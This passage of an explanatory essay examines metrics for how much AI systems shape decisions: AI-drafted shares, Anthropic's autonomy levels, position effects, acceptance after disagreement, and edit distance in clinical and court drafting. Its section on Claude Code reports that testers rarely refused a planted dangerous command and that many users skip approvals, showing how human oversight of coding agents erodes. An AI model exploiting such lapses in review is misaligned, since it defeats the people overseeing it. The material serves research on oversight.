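A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. The objection also applies to decisions. If easier memo-writing led the invented department to make 100 extra decisions a year, all from AI drafts, the AI-drafted share would rise from 84% to 92%, even though the department still adopted 16 staff drafts. Publishing the two counts alongside the share would show this.

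### Who "leads" the research

Anthropic's newer measure covers tasks, so it is somewhat closer to decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documents to rate its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person writes a high-level prompt and supervises while AI does most of the task. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

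The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The paper criticizes forecasts of AI progress for relying heavily on things that are easy to measure, and proposes looking at research tasks directly. It lists more than sixty tasks, and Epoch AI used its own judgment to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

Anthropic also relied on judgment, but used its own AI models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is especially important because more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, and a slightly looser reading of "close direction" could move much of that up a level. Human coders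 could check the ratings by independently rating a sample.

Even a perfectly rated AL4 task begins with a person's high-level prompt. In one Anthropic project on supervising AI models, AI agents designed every experiment, so the AI share of experimental designs was 100%, but the researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic defines AL5 as work in which an AI system identifies the problem and completes the work alone, and it reports no work at that level.

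Anthropic has also compared individual research choices, though it measured whose suggestion was better, not whose people adopted. It asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's move had been strong, models won only about 20% of the time. The percentage therefore depends heavily on which decisions are counted.

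On October 17, 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August value. In November, the nonprofit METR published a review based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR studied the speed of progress, so its review doesn't confirm the 80% or the 26% figure. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

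### Plans for AI-drafted regulations

Government regulations are much closer to the invented department's decisions than code is, but the available figures are weaker. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's AI system Gemini. One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration for more than 100 employees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

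This percentage is a claim about how much of the work on a regulation the software could do, not a count of regulations drafted with AI. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a regulation to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, but it was still unpublished, so it couldn't be counted as a final decision.

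To measure the share, the department would have to list the regulations it finalized in a year and record who or what first drafted each one. It would also have to decide which parts of each document to count. A US regulation comes with a long preamble that explains it, and the presenter reportedly called most of the content of these preambles "word salad". In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of a proposed regulation, but one employee recalled that the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations appeared to be missing. If the department counted words across the whole document, a regulation could be mostly AI-drafted even if staff wrote every binding sentence. An attribution rule for regulations should therefore treat the binding text separately.

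### Counting where laws begin

Long before AI, political scientists studied who originates decisions by asking how far American laws begin with the president and how far with Congress. Lawrence Chamberlain's book on the subject, *The President, Congress, and Legislation*, came out in 1946, and Reynolds (1947) reviewed it in *Book Reviews and Notices*. Pfiffner (1988), in *The President's Legislative Agenda*, observes that Americans had come to regard the president as their chief legislator only within the previous fifty years, as Franklin Roosevelt and his successors took a much more active role than nineteenth-century presidents.

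A count of enacted laws that began with the president resembles the AI-drafted share, with the president in place of the AI system, and it has similar attribution problems. For example, the health insurance requirement that Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp traced to Republican bills became law in 2010 as part of President Obama's health reform. Giving the whole law a single origin would leave out either the Republican bills or Obama's role. The count also includes only proposals that passed, so it misses any bill that a president held back because Congress would have rejected it.

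The share of laws that begin with the president also differs from the president's success rate. Pfiffner finds that only three presidents (Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Ronald Reagan) had been markedly successful with Congress, despite the White House's elaborate efforts to win it over. Suppose a president sends Congress 400 proposals in a year, 40 of them pass, and Congress enacts 10 other laws. Then 80% of the year's laws came from the president, even though 90% of the president's proposals failed. Similarly, AI drafts supplied 84% of the options the transport department adopted, even though the director turned down 72% of the AI drafts he read.

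## How often the first option is accepted

The transport director may favor AI drafts partly because they tend to be at the top of his memos. The first-option acceptance rate measures how often he takes whatever is there:

first-option acceptance rate = (final decisions that adopted the option shown first) ÷ (all final decisions made from a list of options)

"First" can mean several things. On Mill Street, the bus lane was first on the memo's list, but the chatbot may not have written it first. If the planner had sent the director only the bus lane, it would have been first because there were no other recommendations.

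An organization should count these cases separately, because an option's place on a list matters if readers stop at the top, while the first draft matters if users settle for a chatbot's initial answer. A minister like Wildberger, who goes back to the chatbot four or five times, might rarely use its first draft and still pick the top item on every list it finally gives him. When a memo makes only one recommendation, the reader can only accept or refuse it, so a 76% acceptance rate doesn't mean the same as 76% on memos with four options.

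If a memo lists k options and the director picks one at random, he adopts the first with probability 1/k, which is 25% for four options. When memos vary in length, the department should calculate 1/k for each memo and average the results. For example, if half the memos list two options and half list five, the chance rate is the average of 50% and 20%, or 35%. Dividing one by the average length of 3.5 options would give 29%, which is too low. When a memo makes only one recommendation, the formula gives 100%, which is not a useful baseline.

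### Shuffling the memos

Suppose the invented department picks 50 of its 100 memos at random and has the chatbot rank the four options in each, best first. In the other 50, a computer puts the options in random order.

| Order of options (invented) | Memos | First option adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by the AI system | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Shuffled | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| Expected by chance | 50 | 12.5 | 25% |

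In the ranked memos, the first option has two advantages. It is listed first, and the AI system ranked it best of the four, perhaps correctly. We can't tell from the 76% which advantage mattered.

Shuffling the options separates the effect of position from the effect of quality. Every option is equally likely to be listed first, so the first options are on average no better than the rest. If the director paid no attention to order, he would adopt the first option in about a quarter of the shuffled memos, however much the options differed in quality. He adopted it in 24 of them (48%), so being listed first seems to raise an option's chance of adoption by about 23 percentage points. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since random picks would give 24 or more first options less than once in a thousand tries.

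The ranked and shuffled memos differ by a further 28 points. Both list an option first, but in the ranked memos that option is always the AI system's favorite. The 28 points therefore roughly reflect the content of the favorite, including how well the AI system argued for it.

This is only a rough figure because shuffling also puts the AI system's favorite on top about a quarter of the time. Suppose this happens in 12 of the shuffled memos, and the director adopts the favorite in 9 of them. In the other 38, he adopts the first option 15 times, or 39%. He is then 37 points more likely to adopt the first option when it is the favorite (76% against 39%). The ranked and shuffled memos also have to be presented the same way. If only the ranked memos carry the label "recommended", some of the gap is due to the label.

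With only fifty memos of each kind, the 95% margin of error for the position effect is about 14 points either way, so the effect could be as small as 9 points or as large as 37. The margin for the gap between ranked and shuffled memos is about 18 points either way.

Shuffling the options would also keep the AI-drafted share from being higher just because AI drafts were listed first. But it removes a ranking the director may find useful, so the department might prefer to shuffle only a sample of its memos.

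### Asking people to justify their choices

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) studied students in a university data science class. Each student wrote a short proposal for analyzing educational data and then judged, one at a time, eight suggestions for revising it from the language model GPT-4.1. By design, four suggestions were sound and four were flawed, so the researchers knew which ones students should accept. One flawed suggestion offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted the possible results, or proposed a structure unsuited to a proposal.

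The students could accept as many suggestions as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some students to only accept or reject each suggestion, and others to also write a brief reason for every decision, including acceptances.

| Result | Decision only (65 students) | Decision with a written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
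| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Having students write reasons reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but that could easily be chance. Fewer students accepted every suggestion, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the drop in accepting flawed ones.

The students became much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, as the gap in acceptance between the two grew from 16 points to 45. Because half the suggestions were flawed, overall acceptance fell only from 73% to about 64%. Someone who tracked only overall acceptance would conclude that the students had become a little harder to please.

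Another group of 62 students could accept all eight suggestions at once, as many commercial tools allow, and 32% of them did. The share was almost the same, 31%, among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, so requiring more clicks did not seem to help.

It is less clear why writing reasons helped. The extra time it took may have helped, or being asked for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues point out that if students had only become more suspicious, they should also have accepted fewer sound suggestions, but they did not.

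Many of the students' written reasons had little substance. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some gave exactly the same reason for rejecting every flawed one. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of the 24 gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked a suggestion properly.

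The acceptance rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because half the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, a far higher share than current models produce, and the exercise was ungraded. Every student also saw the suggestions in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether position mattered.

### Counting only the cases where people disagreed

People may accept a recommendation because they had already reached the same conclusion. To exclude these cases, an organization can ask for a person's own choice before revealing the AI system's:

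acceptance after disagreement = (cases in which the person switched to the AI system's choice) ÷ (cases in which the person's own first choice was different)

Suppose the director read the options in the 50 ranked memos without the ranking, wrote down his choice, and only then saw which option the chatbot had ranked first. In 30 memos, he had already chosen that option. In the other 20, he had chosen a different one, and he switched to the chatbot's top-ranked option in 8. He would adopt the top-ranked option in 38 of the 50 memos, the same 76% as before, but his rate of acceptance after disagreement would be 8 out of 20, or 40%.

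Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed this kind of disagreement in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. On average, people and the AI system disagreed in about a third of cases:

- In 21% of all cases, the AI system disagreed and was right. People switched to its answer 34% of the time.
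- In 13% of all cases, it disagreed and was wrong. People kept their own answer 80% of the time and switched in the other 20%.

Based on these figures, people took about 29% of the advice they disagreed with. Their final answers matched the AI system's in about 76% of all cases, assuming nobody who agreed with it at first changed their mind. In most of the matching cases, people had the same answer to begin with, so the 76% alone could give the impression that they deferred to the AI system more often than they did.

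A low rate of acceptance after disagreement isn't necessarily good either. The AI systems were right 77% of the time overall, but people turned down about two thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen any AI advice, settles each disagreement. This tiebreaker sided with the AI system 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, so tiebreakers accepted more bad answers as well as more good ones. The procedure was still more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because the AI systems were right more often than wrong.

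The tiebreaker procedure would give an organization a record of disagreements, and the only extra effort would be involving a second person in many of the decisions (22% to 49%, depending on the dataset). Asking the director to note his own choice first would take less effort, but writing it down might make him more reluctant to change his mind, which could lower the rate being measured.

The results may also transfer poorly to the director's work. The tasks were yes-or-no questions with a correct answer, and there is no known correct answer for Mill Street. Only five of the ten studies had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice, so the averages probably rest partly on comparisons between different people. Even a choice the director makes before seeing the ranking doesn't show what he would have chosen without AI, because the chatbot drafted most of the options on his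 list.

### When high acceptance is selective

People who accept most of what an AI system proposes may still be checking it. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) observed eight people using an AI system to turn sketches into animations. The system first proposed which pen strokes belonged to the same object, such as a bird or a branch, and then how each object should move. At each stage, participants could accept the proposal, fix it by hand or ask for a new one.

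Participants accepted 27 of the 32 proposals (84%) immediately, including 15 of 16 for objects and 12 of 16 for movements. Five of the eight participants stepped in at least once. In interviews, they said they fixed small errors themselves, such as a stroke assigned to the wrong object, but preferred to ask for a new proposal when the error was larger, such as movement in the wrong direction.

This is some evidence that people can accept most proposals and still notice the bad ones, but it's limited, because a gap as large as the one between 15 and 12 out of 16 would arise by chance about a third of the time. Not every accepted proposal was right. Some participants let small deviations through because fixing them didn't seem worth the trouble, while others liked a movement they hadn't expected. Correcting a movement did take longer, with a median of 93 seconds for proposals that people changed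 and 37 for those they accepted immediately.

The study also shows how much the rate depends on what counts as accepting the first draft. Participants accepted 84% of the 32 first proposals unchanged. They accepted two more after repairs by hand, which brings the figure to 91%. They eventually accepted some version of every proposal, so a record of only the final approvals would show 100%. Records of written work have the same problem, since a clinician who sends an AI-drafted reply may have rewritten most of it first.

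### Approving what coding agents do

Programmers who use AI agents make these decisions far more often than a transport director does. Claude Code can ask its users for permission before it runs a command on their computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

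A plan resembles the options in a memo more than a single command does, because it sets out a course of action before the work begins. A combined approval rate would hide the difference between plans and permission requests. For example, at the reported rates, a user who received 95 permission requests and five plans would reject two of the plans but still approve about 95% of everything.

Most commands are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them could be reasonable. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This suggests that approving becomes a habit, though Anthropic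 doesn't state whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to highlight the result, because it was arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, planting a known bad request tests attention much better than an approval rate does, which is also why Tao and colleagues included flawed suggestions.

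An approval rate also leaves out requests that people never see. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on the same research by Anthropic, puts the figure at over 40% for users who have run 750 sessions. If experienced users stop reviewing commands, they drop out of the approval rate, which could then stay the same or fall while people exercise less control.

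Programmers approve nearly every request and clinicians override most software alerts, but in both cases the common response is the one that lets people continue working. These rates may therefore depend as much on which response is easier as on how far people trust the software.

### When refusing takes more work

An organization's rules can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next immigration action for officials to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The group worries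 that officials with heavy caseloads will approve recommendations because it is less work.

In a statement published with Privacy International's complaint to a UK regulator, representatives of people affected by the tool said that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. This fits the reported rule, but it doesn't show how often officials accept recommendations they would otherwise have rejected.

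In the *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information in the UK, the Home Office states that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It describes IPIC as a set of rules for prioritizing cases, which does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application. Accepting a recommendation also takes some work, because staff must then enter the action in a separate casework system.

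The ICO accepted this description of the tool, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. These answers also don't contradict the claim that only rejections need an explanation.

Requiring an explanation for every rejection can raise acceptance without changing anyone's opinion of the recommendations. Suppose an official reads 100 recommendations and would reject 20 of them if accepting and rejecting took equal effort. She feels strongly about ten of the 20 and has milder doubts about the rest. If each explanation takes five minutes, she might write one for each of the ten strong cases and accept the other ten. Her acceptance rate would rise from 80% to 90%, and there would be no record of her milder doubts.

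Officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which could raise the acceptance rate further. If the records show only the final response, a rejection that an official later reverses counts as an acceptance. A log of both the first and final responses would show how often this happened.

One option can be easier to adopt than the others even without an official rule. The hypothetical planner might attach a ready-to-sign decision to only the first of the four options in each memo. The director could sign that option today, but he would have to wait a week for staff to write up any of the others. If the planner did this after the computer had shuffled the options, the measured position effect would include the convenience of signing immediately.

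The department could attach a ready-to-sign decision to all four options, or to none. If it wants reasons, it could require them for every choice, as Tao and colleagues did. It would take less work to pick a random sample of decisions and ask the director for his reasons only after he has chosen. He would then be as likely to have to explain accepting the first option as rejecting it.

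## How much a draft is changed before adoption

The director can accept an option and still change it, as he did when he limited the Mill Street bus lane to twelve months. The AI-drafted share and the first-option acceptance rate would have been the same if he had signed the draft unchanged, but edit distance should reflect the change.

The usual version, *Levenshtein distance*, counts insertions, deletions and substitutions either by word or by character. Suppose a draft reads "Build the lane" and the adopted text reads "Build a trial lane". A program compares each opening part of the draft (rows) with each opening part of the adopted text (columns):

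| | (nothing) | build | a | trial | lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| build | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| lane | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

1. Fill in the top row and the left column by counting. For example, getting from nothing to "build a trial" takes three insertions.
2. For every other cell, work out three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ (a substitution) or plus 0 if they match.
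3. Write the smallest of the three in the cell.
4. Read the distance from the bottom right cell.

The distance is 2 words, because "the" becomes "a" and "trial" is new. Counted by character, it is 6, because the program keeps the "t" of "the" as the first letter of "trial", which no human editor would do. Counting characters is better for judging small corrections, since a fixed typo counts as one character rather than a whole new word, but word counts are easier to interpret in a decision.

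A distance of 10 is a lot in a twelve-word sentence and very little in a ten-page memo, so analysts often *normalize* the distance by dividing it by length. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing kept in place). Dividing by the length of the draft can give more than 1. If a ten-word draft grows to forty words, the distance is at least 30 and the normalized distance is at least 3. An organization that publishes the figure should state which length it used.

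### A small edit can reverse a decision

If the director changes the draft "The lane shall be closed to cars" to "The lane shall not be closed to cars", the distance is 1. The longer text has eight words, so the normalized distance is 0.125, but the decision is now the opposite. If he instead writes "Cars may no longer use the lane", at least seven word edits are needed. The distance is 7, or 1.0 when normalized, but the decision is the same as in the draft.

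Other common scores have the same problem. *ROUGE-1*, designed for judging summaries, and *BLEU-1*, designed for judging translations, both count the single words that two texts share, in any order. With the draft as the reference, ROUGE-1 divides this count by the number of words in the draft, so it shows how much of the draft survived. BLEU-1 divides it by the number of words in the adopted text, so it shows how much of that text matches the draft. BLEU-1 also lowers the score when the adopted text is shorter than the draft.

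*Translation edit rate* works like edit distance, but it counts moving a phrase as one edit and divides the total by the length of the edited text. Changing "From May the lane is closed to cars" to "The lane is closed to cars from May" takes four edits under Levenshtein distance, two deletions and two insertions. Translation edit rate counts the change as one move, so the result is 1/8 instead of 4/8.

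| Measure | "The lane shall not be closed to cars" | "Cars may no longer use the lane" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 7 |
| Normalized edit distance | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.875 | 0.43 |
| Translation edit rate | 0.125 | 0.86 |
| Effect on the decision | Reversed | None |

All five measures rate the reversed decision as closer to the draft than the paraphrase is. ROUGE-1 does not detect the added "not", because the reversed decision still contains every word of the draft.

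### Drafted replies to patients

Much of the evidence on how people edit AI drafts comes from hospitals, where software drafts replies to patients' messages. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, from March to June 2024. The language model GPT-4 drafted the replies. Clinicians saw each draft beside the patient's message and chose to start from it or from a blank page, but they could not send the draft immediately.

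Clinicians sent 919 replies and began 529 of them (58%) from the draft. Some might have clicked on the draft by mistake and then deleted it, so the researchers also applied a BLEU-1 cutoff of 0.1, which they interpret as a 10% match in words. The 227 replies that passed were 43% of those begun from a draft and 25% of all replies.

| How the reply began | Replies | Median ROUGE-1 | Median BLEU-1 | Median "words adjusted" | Median words in draft and reply |
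|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 46% | 49 and 34 |
| Draft, below the cutoff | 302 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 51% | 50 and 37 |
| Draft, at or above the cutoff | 227 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 18% | 53 and 54 |

The scores for the 302 replies below the cutoff are puzzling. If a 37-word reply kept 58% of a 50-word draft, the two would share 29 words, or 78% of the reply. Even with the penalty for short texts, BLEU-1 would be about 0.55 rather than 0.01. This gap seems too large to come from comparing group medians, which don't have to fit together exactly. The software may have scored runs of up to four words, a common default for BLEU, instead of single words.

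These replies shared far more words with the drafts than the blank-page replies did (0.58 against 0.16). Their writers probably kept parts of the drafts, so 25% is likely too low an estimate of the share of replies that kept something from the AI.

According to a note under the table, the "words adjusted" column gives the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft, so it doesn't measure how much of the wording changed. If a clinician replaced all fifty words of a draft with fifty others, the column would show 0%. "Cars may no longer use the lane" would also score 0%.

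Starting from the draft didn't save a significant amount of time. Clinicians whose replies passed the cutoff wrote for a median of 74 seconds, compared with 88 seconds from a blank page, but they took longer to begin, so the totals were 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians whose replies fell below the cutoff spent the longest writing, at 100 seconds. Use of the draft varied by specialty, with neurologists starting 95% of their replies from it and oncologists 21%, although every specialty had the same prompts.

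The 58% is high compared with earlier deployments. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. The 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. In the same deployment, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

A later study of 75 health professionals in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), reports a usage rate of 19.4% between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompts.

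These rates may have different denominators. Groningen's 58% is a share of the replies that clinicians sent. NYU's Stern School of Business describes the 19.4% as a share of the cases in which the software showed a draft. The New York software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. If a hospital's software wrote 1,000 drafts and its clinicians sent 200 replies, 40 of which they started from a draft, the rate would be 20% of replies but 4% of drafts.

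There are few figures for newer systems. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) analyzes 1,570 messages, and clinicians used the AI draft for 132 of them, or 8%. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or past messages. In the live pilots, adoption was low and nearly all drafts needed editing.

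Drafts from newer models may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that replies from two models run by a hospital would take less effort to edit than drafts from Epic, the records company that also supplied Groningen's software. However, the study compared replies to 51 selected messages rather than drafts in live use. The published rates of use mostly describe GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so they may be a poor guide to what clinicians do with current models.

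Edit distance also leaves out the drafts that people reject. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails*, the drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Measuring edits only on the drafts they used would make the AI look better than it was. The invented transport director turned down 216 AI-drafted options last year, none of which would have an edit distance.

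Clinicians seem to edit replies more heavily than visit notes, which software drafts by listening to the appointment. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. But the vendor's editing data was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

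A few heavy editors can distort an average. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) groups 207 clinicians by how they edited drafted notes. It classes 175 of them as moderate editors and 28 as high-intensity editors. The high-intensity editors removed, on average, about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate editors, so the average for the two groups combined is roughly double that of the moderate editors alone.

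*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes two ways drafted replies can go wrong. Clinicians may have to edit them so heavily that the drafts add to their work, or they may send poor passages to patients unedited. A low edit distance suggests that the draft needed little editing work, but the clinician may have sent it without checking it.

### Editing depends on who people think wrote the draft

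Knowing how much people edit drafts by other people helps in interpreting how much they edit AI drafts. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each. Some received the original abstracts of published papers, and others received abstracts GPT-4o wrote from the same papers. About half of each group knew whether a human or an AI had written the abstracts.

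Each participant could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract that the participant had edited. The software blocked copying and pasting so that participants would not edit elsewhere.

| Abstract | Mean edit distance (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
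| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When the source was hidden, participants changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts than in the human-written ones, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. When they knew the source, the gap was 37 characters and could easily be due to chance. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones when the source was hidden.

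People edited the same abstracts 20% less when they knew a human had written them. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the reason is social. If the transport director knows which options his own staff wrote, he may edit them less out of politeness, which would then explain part of any difference between his edits to staff drafts and to AI drafts.

In the experiment, more editing was associated with a higher chance of acceptance, but the group that edited least had the highest acceptance rate. The differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that light editing was better, though they suggest that reviewers' decisions depended on more than the amount of editing.

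The distances are also only a rough measure of editing. Hazra and colleagues didn't divide them by length, so a difference in length between the human and AI abstracts could account for part of the gap. In every group the standard deviation was larger than the mean, which suggests that a few heavy edits raised the averages considerably. And although the software recorded every keystroke, the distance compares only the starting and final texts, so someone who rewrote a paragraph and then restored it would have a distance of zero.

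### Recording what an edit changes

One remedy is to code each edit by its effect. An edit is *substantive* if it changes who must, may or must not do something, what they must do, or when and under what conditions. Any other edit is a wording edit. Adding "not" to the sentence about cars is substantive, while the seven-word paraphrase is a wording edit. On Mill Street, the director's "for twelve months" and the lawyer's clause on deliveries are both substantive.

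Suppose the invented department codes the 84 AI-drafted options that the director adopted last year:

| Edits to the draft (invented) | Normalized distance below 0.1 | 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None, or wording only | 40 | 16 |
| At least one substantive edit | 18 | 10 |

If the department treated a distance of 0.1 or more as a sign that people had changed the decision, it would flag 26 options. Only 10 of those had a substantive edit, and it would miss 18 other options that had one.

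Real drafts also show that people can keep much of an AI's text while dropping the option it proposed. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft to a patient who wanted a different dose of a medicine. The physician kept four of its nine sentences word for word, including the remarks about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand, but dropped its offer to write the new prescription. Instead, the physician worried that the dose was fairly high and asked what the patient thought.

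The edits that matter may also depend on local knowledge. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. One of the main kinds of edit adapted a generic answer to local practice and local patients' expectations. Such an edit can change what a patient should do even if it is only a few words long.

In one part of the study, the doctors told the AI how to change the draft instead of editing it themselves. This took less effort but introduced errors. Instructing the AI also makes edit distance harder to interpret. If a user like Wildberger asks a chatbot for four revisions and adopts the last one unchanged, the distance from the last draft is zero, but the distance from the first may be large, and the AI typed every change. An organization should therefore decide which draft to measure from, and record who requested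 each change as well as who typed it.

Coding changes in meaning takes much more work than running a program, though an organization can limit it to one kind of meaning. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts and final versions of 62,811 sections of medical notes to see how clinicians changed hedges such as "probably". Changing "probable fracture" to "fracture" removes only one word but could affect treatment. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and replaced only 52,542, so they cut and added material more often than they reworded it, which a single measure of the distance between draft and final version would not show.

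Another remedy is to compare the texts clause by clause. Suppose the Mill Street draft had four clauses, the director's three words went into one of them, and the lawyer's forty-word clause became the fifth. The edit distance is 43 words, 40 of them the lawyer's. A comparison by clause would show three clauses kept, one changed and one added. Reordering the clauses also wouldn't affect the result if the analyst matches each clause to its closest counterpart wherever it appears.

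But clauses can depend on each other. If the lawyer changed the definition of "car" to include taxis, every clause about cars would have a new meaning, though only the definition would count as changed. A coder should therefore read the whole text before judging any one clause. Both remedies also work only if the organization has kept the original draft.

### Judges who adopted drafts word for word

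The edit distance between an AI draft and the adopted text is zero when people adopt the draft unchanged. Courts offer an example of adopting drafts from before the use of AI. In Texas, a prisoner under a death sentence can ask a state judge to review claims such as a failure by the trial lawyer to investigate. The prosecution and the defense each propose "findings of fact and conclusions of law", and the judge then issues the court's own. Higher courts usually defer to the judge's version.

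*The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) compares prosecutors' proposals with judges' findings in Harris County, which includes Houston. It covers 191 contested sets of findings signed since 1995. Judges adopted 20,261 of the prosecutors' 21,275 proposed findings and conclusions verbatim, or 95%. In 183 of the 191 sets, they adopted everything. In 167, they left the heading unchanged, so it still described the document as the prosecution's proposal.

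The 5% of findings that judges didn't adopt verbatim all came from the other eight sets. Judges left nearly every proposal uncorrected, so the 5% average doesn't mean they made a few corrections to each one.

An unedited draft may still have been checked, but Steiker and colleagues have other evidence of cursory review. One judge adopted 105 findings and conclusions the day after prosecutors filed them. Another signed the prosecution's supplemental findings in Ray Freeney's case before Freeney had submitted his own. In Anthony Medina's case, the judge adopted 254 findings and conclusions that repeatedly misspelled the name of one of his trial lawyers. Uncorrected mistakes like this are useful evidence because a careful reader would probably have fixed them.

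Steiker and colleagues worked at a law school's capital punishment clinic, and Marcus represented Medina in later proceedings, so they were not neutral, but their counts come from court files that others can check. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Freeney's case in May 2019 and gave no reasons.

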